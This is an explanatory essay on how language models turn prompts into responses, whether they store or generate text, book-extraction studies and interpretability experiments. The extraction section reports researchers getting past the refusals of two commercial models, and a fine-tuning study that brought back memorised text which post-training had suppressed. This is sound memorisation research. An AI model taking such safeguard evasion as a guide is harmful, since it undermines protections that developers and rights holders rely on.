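# Storage or generation: how to describe what a language model does between prompt and response

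## What happens between a prompt and a response

A language model is a neural network that developers have trained to predict the next piece of a text. Each run produces one prediction, and the model writes longer passages by running repeatedly, with each predicted piece added to the text before the next run. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who opened that file would find no sentences in it. When the file is loaded onto suitable hardware and given a question, the model produces an answer. Sometimes the answer is text that nobody has written before, and sometimes it reproduces existing text, such as a poem that William Blake published in 1794.

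People disagree about how to describe a language model. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that a model is a cultural technology that passes on what people wrote, like a photocopier or a printing press. In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG of the web", a compressed copy that has lost some detail. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) prefer the term "interlocutor automaton", meaning a machine that can hold a conversation and carry out tasks without being an autonomous agent. On the simulator view, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace through the earlier literature in *Where is the Mind?*, a model is an engine that can produce a vast range of characters. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language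 Models* that users talk to quasi-agents, which have something like beliefs and desires and belong to a single thread of conversation.

The choice of description matters most when an output causes harm or earns praise, because each description draws attention to a different party: the people who wrote the training texts, the company that copied them, the company that runs the machine, the user who set the scene, or the system itself.

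### From text to scores

Barandiaran and Almendros go through the process for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 whose dimensions are public. Later models are larger and their makers reveal less about them, but the basic architecture has stayed the same.

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Elephants don't play" becomes five tokens: *Ele*, *phants*, *don*, *'t* and *play*. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and the network replaces that number with a vector, here a list of 12,288 numbers. Training places the vectors of tokens with similar uses near each other, such as those for "cat" and "tiger". The network also adds information about each token's position, since word order matters.

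The vectors then go through 96 blocks of arithmetic, one after another. Each block begins with attention, a step that adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. As Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*, the network computes three more vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes in. This is how "bank" gets very different vectors after "I went to the river" and "I deposited money at the". The second half of the block transforms each vector separately. After the last block, the network turns the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary.

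One such run is called a forward pass. It consists of arithmetic and involves no search through documents. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion operations to handle 2,000 tokens. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would need about 500 million years to finish.

### From scores to a sentence

The scores are not yet probabilities. A function called softmax converts them, in the form that *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives:

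p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting outside the network that controls how spread out the probabilities are.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words: cat, ball and car. Suppose their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature (T) of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential, so the gaps widen and "cat" gets a larger share of the probability. A high temperature narrows the gaps and spreads the probability more evenly.

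| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(The rows may not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

The software now draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the draw to a roulette wheel whose segments differ in width. Two separate runs would pick the same token about 51 per cent of the time at T = 1 and about 77 per cent at T = 0.5. If the probabilities were spread the same way at ten steps in a row, two runs would agree on all ten roughly 0.1 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 7 per cent at T = 0.5. Operators can also restrict the draw to the few highest-scoring tokens, or always take the top one, which according to Barolo produces repetitive text.

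The software adds the drawn token to the context, which is all the text the network receives at a given step, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a set limit. If it draws "ball" instead of "cat", every later prediction depends on a sentence about a ball. Each pass yields only one next token, even when the network's internal state already favours a later word.

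The loop is a few lines of ordinary code. In *Winter Garden*, the writer Robin Sloan shows the code and argues that "the model" is really the forward pass. On that reading, the loop and the random draw, which together turn predictions into text, are outside the model.

After its first phase of training, a network is called a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. To make it answer instead, developers put it through post-training. As Barolo describes it, they first train the network on examples of instructions paired with good responses, then use people's rankings of rival responses to make the preferred kind more probable. Both steps change the weights. The chat software also lays out the conversation as a script, with markers between the turns and the operator's instructions at the top, so that the most probable continuation is the assistant's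 next line.

The assistant is in this sense a character, one of the person-like things with apparently stable dispositions that Keeling and Street (2026) discuss in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Post-training is also one reason Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reject the inference from "developers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens", which they call the redescription fallacy. Their other reason is that we can know what objective shaped a system without knowing everything the system can now do.

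### What lasts and what disappears

Generating a response does not change a model's weights. A company may later collect conversations and train a model on them, but that is a separate process that produces a new set of weights.

Most of the intermediate numbers inside a forward pass, called activations, disappear when the pass ends. The software temporarily keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, because recomputing them at every step would be wasteful. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that this cache is separate from the weights and grows with the length of the text. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers, or about eight million numbers for one token.

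The cache works as a memory within a conversation, but in the standard design it contains nothing that the weights and the text do not already determine. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that generating from the cache is mathematically identical to running the whole text through the network again. (Beckmann and Butlin add that rounding causes very small differences on real hardware.) Services use this equivalence when they move a conversation between servers. One reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and services usually rebuild the cache from the transcript because moving it would cost more. If the service switches to a different model partway through, the old cache is useless, and the new model's cache must also be built from the transcript.

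So the conversation has to be carried from one message to the next as text. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) explains that no information persists between calls and that the application resends the entire conversation each time. When the conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum length the network can take in, the oldest part drops out regardless of its importance. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to Leonard's situation in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

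Some recent models are an increasingly common exception because they combine attention with layers that compress the history into a numerical state of fixed size. Fu and colleagues point out that deleting a fact from the visible prompt does not remove its contribution to that state if the service goes on using it. In their experiments on such models, private facts could still be inferred from the state after the conversation had moved on to public topics. In such cases, the visible text does not show everything that shapes the next token.

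### From a reply to hours of work

A forward pass has a fixed number of blocks, which limits the computation available for each token. Developers work around this limit by training models to write intermediate steps, or reasoning tokens, before they answer. Chat interfaces often hide these tokens or show them separately, but they enter the context like any other text and influence what follows. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve problems with too many dependent steps for a single pass. They also cite evidence that the written steps can be invalid even when the final answer is correct, so the steps are an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer.

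Tools connect the loop to systems outside the text. Barolo's example is a question about today's weather in Vienna. Without tools, a model can only produce an invented forecast or a statement that it has no current data. With them, it can output a structured request that names a function and a place. An ordinary program reads the request, queries a weather service and adds the result to the context, and generation resumes. If a payment system replaces the weather service, the same mechanism spends money. The network still only produces tokens, and the surrounding program, which people wrote and connected to a bank account, turns them into a transaction.

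With external memory, the software saves notes or summaries outside the model and puts them back into the context window when they seem relevant. A job can then continue after its early stages have dropped out of the window.

Together these additions let developers build what the industry calls agents, which are systems that plan, call a tool, check the result and try something else, perhaps for hours, without anyone monitoring them. A user's twenty-word instruction may end up among hundreds of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them the model's own output or the results of tools. Mistakes can accumulate. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that even 98 per cent accuracy is not very reassuring when no human is there to step in. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and a single failure ruins the job, a task of fifty steps succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. Real systems can do better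 than this because later steps can catch earlier errors, but the outcome then depends on the system's own checks rather than a person's.

### Storage, generation and dispositions

People understandably say that a model stores its answers. Using a model adds nothing to its weights, so anything it can recite without help must already be there in some form. For example, a model always or nearly always completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat".

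Others say, just as understandably, that the model generates its responses, because the file contains no sentences and each response takes fresh computation and usually a series of random draws. The weights also could not be a literal table of prompts and replies. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3.2 × 10^23 different five-token prompts, nearly two trillion times the number of weights in GPT-3. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses by looking up the user's words in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are Blockheads because the models, though they memorise some passages word for word, also produce text that is absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise.

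This rules out the crudest version of the storage view but not subtler ones. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether memorisation and a kind of probabilistic table look-up drive all of a model's behaviour, or whether the network also processes information using internal representations, as brains do. Yetman argues that such representations drive at least some of the behaviour.

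A third option is to speak of dispositions, which avoids the choice between the two verbs. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever breaks it. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, distinguishes the fragility (the disposition) from the blow (the circumstance) and the shattering (the manifestation). We wouldn't say the shattering was stored in the glass, but the blow alone doesn't explain it either, since the same blow leaves a steel cup in one piece. The traditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s, ties a disposition to a conditional statement, such as "the glass would shatter or crack if someone dropped or knocked it."

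For a language model, the context is the circumstance, the response is the manifestation, and the weights correspond to the glass's physical structure. Training settles a very long list of conditionals that specify how probable each next token would be in each possible context, though nearly all of those contexts will never occur.

Describing a model's behaviour as a disposition is compatible with the storage view. A music CD stores a song, and it also has a disposition to play that song when someone puts it in a player. Talking about dispositions makes the question more precise, because we can ask how many different circumstances bring out a behaviour and how much the behaviour changes with them. A poem that comes out word for word after one sort of request is close to a recording, while a tendency to explain any refund policy politely is much less like one.

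Researchers can test whether models have tendencies that hold steady across different wordings. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) left open whether they have robust dispositions to act. Smolin and Wilder have since studied a related question in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different requests, some for a probability and some for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number from a model's answers to some of these requests and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less consistent.

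Smolin and Wilder interpret the number as a degree of belief. A sceptic could accept all their figures but speak only of a disposition to answer consistently. Whether the belief differs from the disposition depends on one's theory of belief. The dispositionalists whom *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses hold that believing something is just having the right dispositions. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge, which requires more than behaviour because the internal states behind the behaviour must also have a suitable structure.

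### Responsibility and agency

Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop's rules exclude. Causal responsibility means having helped bring this about. It may belong to the people whose writing went into the training data, the developers, the raters who preferred confident answers, the employee who wrote the chatbot's instructions, the customer who phrased the question, and the random draw that produced "yes" where another run would have produced "no". Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. It usually requires that someone knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted differently, so a random draw cannot have it. Legal responsibility means being answerable in law, and it can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake.

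Beckmann and Butlin note that people are generally held accountable only for their own actions, and that some may want to extend this practice to AI. Anyone who did so would first have to say whether the weights, the conversation or the character should be held accountable.

Disputes about whether a model is an agent often depend on how strictly "agent" is defined. Under a minimal definition that Millière and Buckner take from Patrick Butlin's work, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to reach a goal over several steps. Barandiaran and Almendros use a much stricter definition, drawn from theories that tie the mind to a living body. They require an autonomous agent to be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A program that learns to win at chess could meet the first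 definition but fall far short of the second. Neither definition determines who is responsible for a bad refund promise, since the law can hold a company liable for a broken machine that nobody would call an agent.

### Three test prompts

We can compare the descriptions using three requests. The model runs the same loop for each, but the requests differ in where the content comes from and what the output does.

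A user might ask a model to recite a famous poem, such as Blake's "The Tyger". If the context contains no copy and the model has no search tool, the words can only come through its weights. The term "memorisation" fits this case naturally. A model has memorised a training text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text from the model.

A model can also answer a customer's question about refunds in new words. Suppose a woman asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return headphones she has already opened. The shop has put its policy into the context, which supplies the facts, while the weights supply the English and the polite tone. If the shop forgot to include the policy, the model would generate text just as smoothly, but it might give a rule that sounds like a typical shop's policy and is wrong for this shop.

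The last is to complete a task with tools, such as moving a dental appointment to next week and telling everyone whose meetings it affects. The model's output includes requests to a calendar and an email program, and much of the content comes from what those programs return. Most people will care less about the wording of the messages than about whether the right appointment moved and whether the emails went only to the people affected.

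## Extraction experiments: how much training text a model holds

The request to recite "The Tyger" is the easiest of these to study, because anyone can compare the output with the original. Researchers have made the same comparison with whole novels, and their results bear on whether a model can be described as a store of text.

### A blurry copy and a database of programs

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), the source of the comparison between a language model and a compressed copy, opens with an incident from 2013, when workers at a German construction company noticed that their Xerox photocopier was altering the floor plan of a house. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave 14.13 for all of them. To save memory, the machine stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and it had done this with the three labels. The false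 numbers were sharp, so nothing on the page looked wrong.

Lossy compression makes a file smaller by discarding detail, which the software replaces with plausible guesses when someone opens the file. On Chiang's account, ChatGPT has kept much of the information on the web but not the exact words, so a user who looks for an exact quotation will get only an approximation. He attributes invented facts to the same process that produced the wrong room sizes. If he is right, the model should paraphrase, make confident errors wherever the lost detail mattered, and not reproduce long passages exactly.

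The AI researcher François Chollet, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), compares a model to an unusual database that holds small programs as well as data. Its contents lie in a continuous space, so a query can land between two entries and return a blend of them, which may be useful or false. Chollet starts from word2vec, a 2013 system that turned words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a point close to "queen". Chollet argues that language models contain millions of similar but far more complex operations, such as rewriting a text in the style of Shakespeare. The prompt selects the operation and supplies the text to rewrite.

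If that is right, a model can apply a stored operation to new material and produce text that was never stored, and small changes in a prompt's wording should give slightly different results. Exact copies are also possible, since a query might match a stored entry exactly. Chollet offers this as one of several useful mental models.

### How researchers measure memorisation

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens from a text in the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 English words.

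A single pass or fail is a crude result, because the software usually draws each token at random. Researchers who can read the model's probabilities can multiply them instead:

P(passage) = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_50

Here p_i is the probability the model assigns to the correct token at step i, given that all earlier tokens are correct. If every p_i is 0.99, the product is 0.61, so the passage appears word for word in 61 per cent of attempts. If every p_i is 0.9, it appears in only 0.5 per cent of attempts, and it takes about 135 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

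A model that gives each correct token in a fifty-token passage a probability of 0.9 will produce the whole passage about once in two hundred attempts. If a model that wasn't trained on the passage gave each correct token a probability of 0.1, its chance of producing all fifty would be 1 in 10^50. The first model has therefore retained a great deal about the passage. No natural line separates the two cases, so "stored" is a matter of degree. Whether a passage counts as stored also depends partly on settings outside the network. If the software always picks the most probable token, the first model will produce the passage every time, because no other token can be more probable than the correct one.

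The chance of an exact match also falls with length. Even with a probability of 0.99 per token, a model reproduces a 1,000-token passage exactly only about once in 23,000 attempts. Researchers who try to extract whole books therefore have to allow small discrepancies.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that output alone does not prove memorisation, because a suitable prompt can get a model to output almost any string, and a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. They measure memorisation by compression instead. A passage to which the model assigns probability P can be encoded in −log2 P bits, so the better the model predicts a passage, the fewer bits the passage takes. They then compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language.

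Suppose the reference model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.1 and the tested model gives each 0.9. Encoding the passage takes about 166 bits with the reference model and about 8 with the tested model. The difference, nearly 160 bits, is what the tested model has retained about this passage beyond what general skill would supply. If both models predict a passage equally well, the difference is zero, even if both could produce it easily. The comparison with compression is also literal here, because any model that predicts text well can be used to compress it.

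### Recovering whole books

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a novel and repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers got around their safeguards. The researchers then compared the output with the book and counted only near-verbatim stretches with at least 100 matching words, in the right order.

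They tried thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. Earlier work had found that Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised most of them, so the sample is a poor guide to the average book. As a control, they added a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late to be in any of the models' training data. No model could correctly continue the opening of that novel or of *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen. The table shows the percentage they recovered of each of the other twelve books.

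| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | – |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 3.9 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
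| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |

(A dash means that the detailed results give no figure. For the first Harry Potter book, the paper's abstract gives slightly higher numbers than its detailed results: 95.8, 76.8, 70.3 and 4.0 per cent.)

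The longest near-verbatim passage was 9,070 words of Harry Potter, produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither chance nor imitation of J. K. Rowling's style can explain a match that long, so the words were in the model's weights.

The columns are not a ranking of the models. Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model, mostly report a single run per book, and warn against comparing the results. GPT-4.1 also scored low partly because it refused to continue, and in the main runs it never got beyond a book's first chapter. When the researchers restarted from the opening sentence of every chapter, they recovered more text. A low percentage is therefore a minimum, and the model may hold much more of the book than the researchers extracted.

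Given the opening of *Beloved*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 102,000 words, slightly more than the novel contains, but fewer than 2,000 of them counted as matches. Some of the rest may be repeated or misplaced passages from the novel, which the measure ignores. But in samples of unmatched text from all four models, the researchers often found the book's characters, themes and plot elements in different wording. In GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones*, for instance, a tall, gaunt figure comes out of the trees much as in the original, but most of the description is new.

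Chiang's comparison predicts roughly this, but it fits only some of the books. A JPEG normally blurs the whole picture, whereas the same weights can yield a nearly perfect copy of *1984* and very little of *Catch-22*.

### Text that fine-tuning brings back

Refusals can hide memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to investigate how much memorised text never appears in normal use. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning.

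For 51 of the books, by 32 authors, the fine-tuning examples came only from Haruki Murakami's work. The models still produced verbatim text by Margaret Atwood, Cormac McCarthy, George R. R. Martin and many others. The fine-tuning cannot have supplied the text of *The Handmaid's Tale*, for example, because it does not appear in Murakami's novels.

How much text the models reproduced depends heavily on how one counts. Liu and colleagues drew 100 outputs for every excerpt and counted a word as recovered if it belonged to a match of at least five words with any output, excluding phrases that were already in the prompt. By this measure, the models fine-tuned on Murakami recovered 48.5 per cent of the average book. But five-word matches are common, and comparing books with outputs meant for unrelated books still gave a score of about 11 per cent. In the Murakami experiment, about three quarters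 of the recovered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6 per cent of them, or less than 3 per cent of the average book, were in matches of more than 50 words.

For some popular books, the share of text reproduced was far above the average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in stretches of more than 50 words. The paper's headline figure of up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book cannot be compared with the percentages in the table above, which include only much longer passages.

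Liu and colleagues varied the fine-tuning text to find out what the fine-tuning was doing. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories released almost no long passages. The researchers infer that the models' original training probably included Woolf and Murakami, and that training on such text again reactivates other text learned at that stage. The experiment is stronger evidence that the models store text than that fine-tuning releases it in this way.

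Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from both before and after post-training, so the two versions could be compared. On the same measure, the base model's coverage reached 92.0 per cent. Post-training reduced coverage to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami brought it back to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Post-training had mostly stopped the model from producing the text, but had not removed it from the weights.

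In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". That claim is hard to defend for the most heavily memorised books, if "store" has its ordinary meaning. Cooper and Grimmelmann examine the separate question of whether the weights are legally a "copy" in *The Files are in the Computer*.

The test books included two of Ted Chiang's story collections. After fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced 157 consecutive words from *Stories of Your Life and Others*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 136 from *Exhalation*. Both models are later than the ChatGPT that Chiang wrote about, but they produced exact sequences of the kind he ruled out in his essay.

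Chollet's database fits these results better. A summary of one passage often brought out text from elsewhere in the book, as happened with about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts triggered the same excerpt. The passages that came out tended to resemble the prompt in content, as we would expect if a query lands in a neighbourhood of related material rather than looking up a page number.

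The results also suggest that training data is the main reason models reproduce some books and not others. The three models come from different companies, yet their scores for individual books had correlations of 0.90 or higher. Books with more ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers, also tended to score higher, perhaps because more of their text circulates online. Excerpts on websites probably don't explain everything, though. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages. About 90 per cent of those over 150 words had no exact match, though only about 13 per cent had no match when the researchers ignored differences in case and punctuation. By contrast, 80 of the 81 books appear in well-known pirated collections. The researchers consider these findings strong circumstantial evidence that some companies trained on complete pirated copies.

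### How much fits in the weights

Extraction gives a minimum for what a model holds. To find a maximum, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no grammar or subject matter to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As they added data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

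Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model, and found a capacity of at least 2.00 bits per parameter on one model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had models memorise random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity therefore depends on what a model has to memorise and how researchers train it.

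These figures still allow a rough calculation for a recent model that Morris and colleagues mention, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is one bit for every 520 training tokens. If ordinary prose takes about 3.3 bits per token, as it does when each correct token has a probability of 0.1, the entire capacity would hold 8.7 billion tokens of verbatim text, or about 0.06 per cent of the training data. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the share would be about 0.01 per cent. The true share should be smaller still, because the weights also have to store grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned.

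The calculation is an extrapolation, since the models in the main capacity measurements had fewer than 7 million parameters. But the true capacity would have to be about 860 times the measured 3.6 bits for the model in the calculation to hold even half of its training data word for word.

A model may still have memorized a particular book. A capacity of 8.7 billion tokens is enough for roughly 78,000 novels as long as the first Harry Potter, so a model can lose more than 99.9 per cent of its training text and still hold many of the works that appeared most often in that text.

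When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, they retained less about particular passages and got better at predicting text they had not seen, which shows that they were learning general patterns. The researchers also predict that, for most modern models, nobody could reliably tell from the model whether an average passage was in its training data.

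### From recited books to other answers

A model that recites *1984* unaided must hold the novel in its weights, but this doesn't show that it retrieves its other answers the same way. The customer who asks about opened headphones gets a reply based on a policy that may have been written last week, too recently for any training text to contain it.

Extraction tests only count matching words, so they cannot show how the model produces such a reply. A close paraphrase of a memorised passage and a sentence composed from scratch would both score zero. The tests can also miss facts, because a model may hold the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia without holding any one sentence that states it. Finding out how it recalls the fact requires looking inside the network. Nor can the tests detect Chollet's small programs, since an operation that rewrites any poem has no original text to compare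 with the output.

Even an exact match with training text doesn't always show that a model memorised it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text containing the value of 2^100, a number with 31 digits. A model that later gives all 31 correctly may have memorised them or worked them out, and the output would be the same. To tell which, researchers could ask for calculations that nobody has written down, or examine what the network computes while it answers.

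## Interpretability experiments: what a model computes while answering

Interpretability researchers study how a model recalls a fact, such as the capital of Australia, by recording the numbers that a forward pass produces. They work out which numbers matter for the answer, then change those numbers partway through a pass. If the answer changes as they predicted, they have some evidence that they understood the computation.

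### Layers that act like a lookup memory

Early work of this kind concentrated on the second half of each block, the feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that one can write this step as a kind of lookup:

output = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + ... + m_n v_n, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

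Here x is the token's vector, and each key k_i and value v_i is a list of numbers. The better x matches a key, the larger m_i becomes and the more of that key's value enters the output. The function f turns negative matches into zero. Attention also uses keys and values, but it computes them from the context, whereas these are weights fixed by training.

Geva and colleagues searched the training data for the passages that best matched individual keys in a 16-layer model. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to surface patterns, such as text ending in a certain word, and keys in the upper layers to topics, such as television programmes. The upper layers' values tended to favour words that often follow such text. These keys and values look a lot like a memory, but the weights do not store the result of adding the values up. Hundreds of keys responded to a typical input, and in at least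 about two thirds of cases, the word that a layer's combined output favoured was not the first choice of any single value.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to change single facts in a language model. They added noise to the vectors for a name such as "the Space Needle", so that the model could no longer place it in Seattle. Then they restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Restoring those of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name, had a strong effect. By altering the weights of one such layer, they got GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the prompt.

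Later work weakened the case that a fact is stored in one place. Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers where tracing located a fact were a poor guide to the layers where editing worked best. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues (2023) showed that edits often fail to change other facts that follow from the edited one. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, a model may still answer "France" when asked which country it is in. This doesn't refute the storage view, since a badly designed database can have the same fault. But a successful edit shows only that changing those weights can change the answer, not that the fact was stored there and nowhere else.

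### From neurons to features

The individual m_i in the formula, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To address this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The second network uses 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any one time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the findings, and the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method. The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them most strongly. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, another to text that is about to name a capital.

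For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final scores. They then removed weak connections and grouped features with related meanings. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed some features or activated others in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

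The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, offered as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and they don't claim to know how common those mechanisms are. The substitute also reproduces the original model imperfectly. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention. Anthropic released software for tracing other companies' open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and researchers from five organisations have published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia.

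### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state and then its capital. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt was still about Dallas.

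A memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain that answer. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so both the two-step inference and the one-step association contributed to the output "Austin".

Another experiment bears on Chollet's suggestion that models hold small programs. The researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applied to, and the language of the answer, and they could change each independently. When they replaced the features for finding an opposite with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". We would expect this if the weights hold an operation that can be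 applied to different inputs. However, the synonym swap required activating the synonym features at six times their normal strength, which may mean they are only part of the mechanism.

### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and favour an answer ending in 5. Together the routes gave 95.

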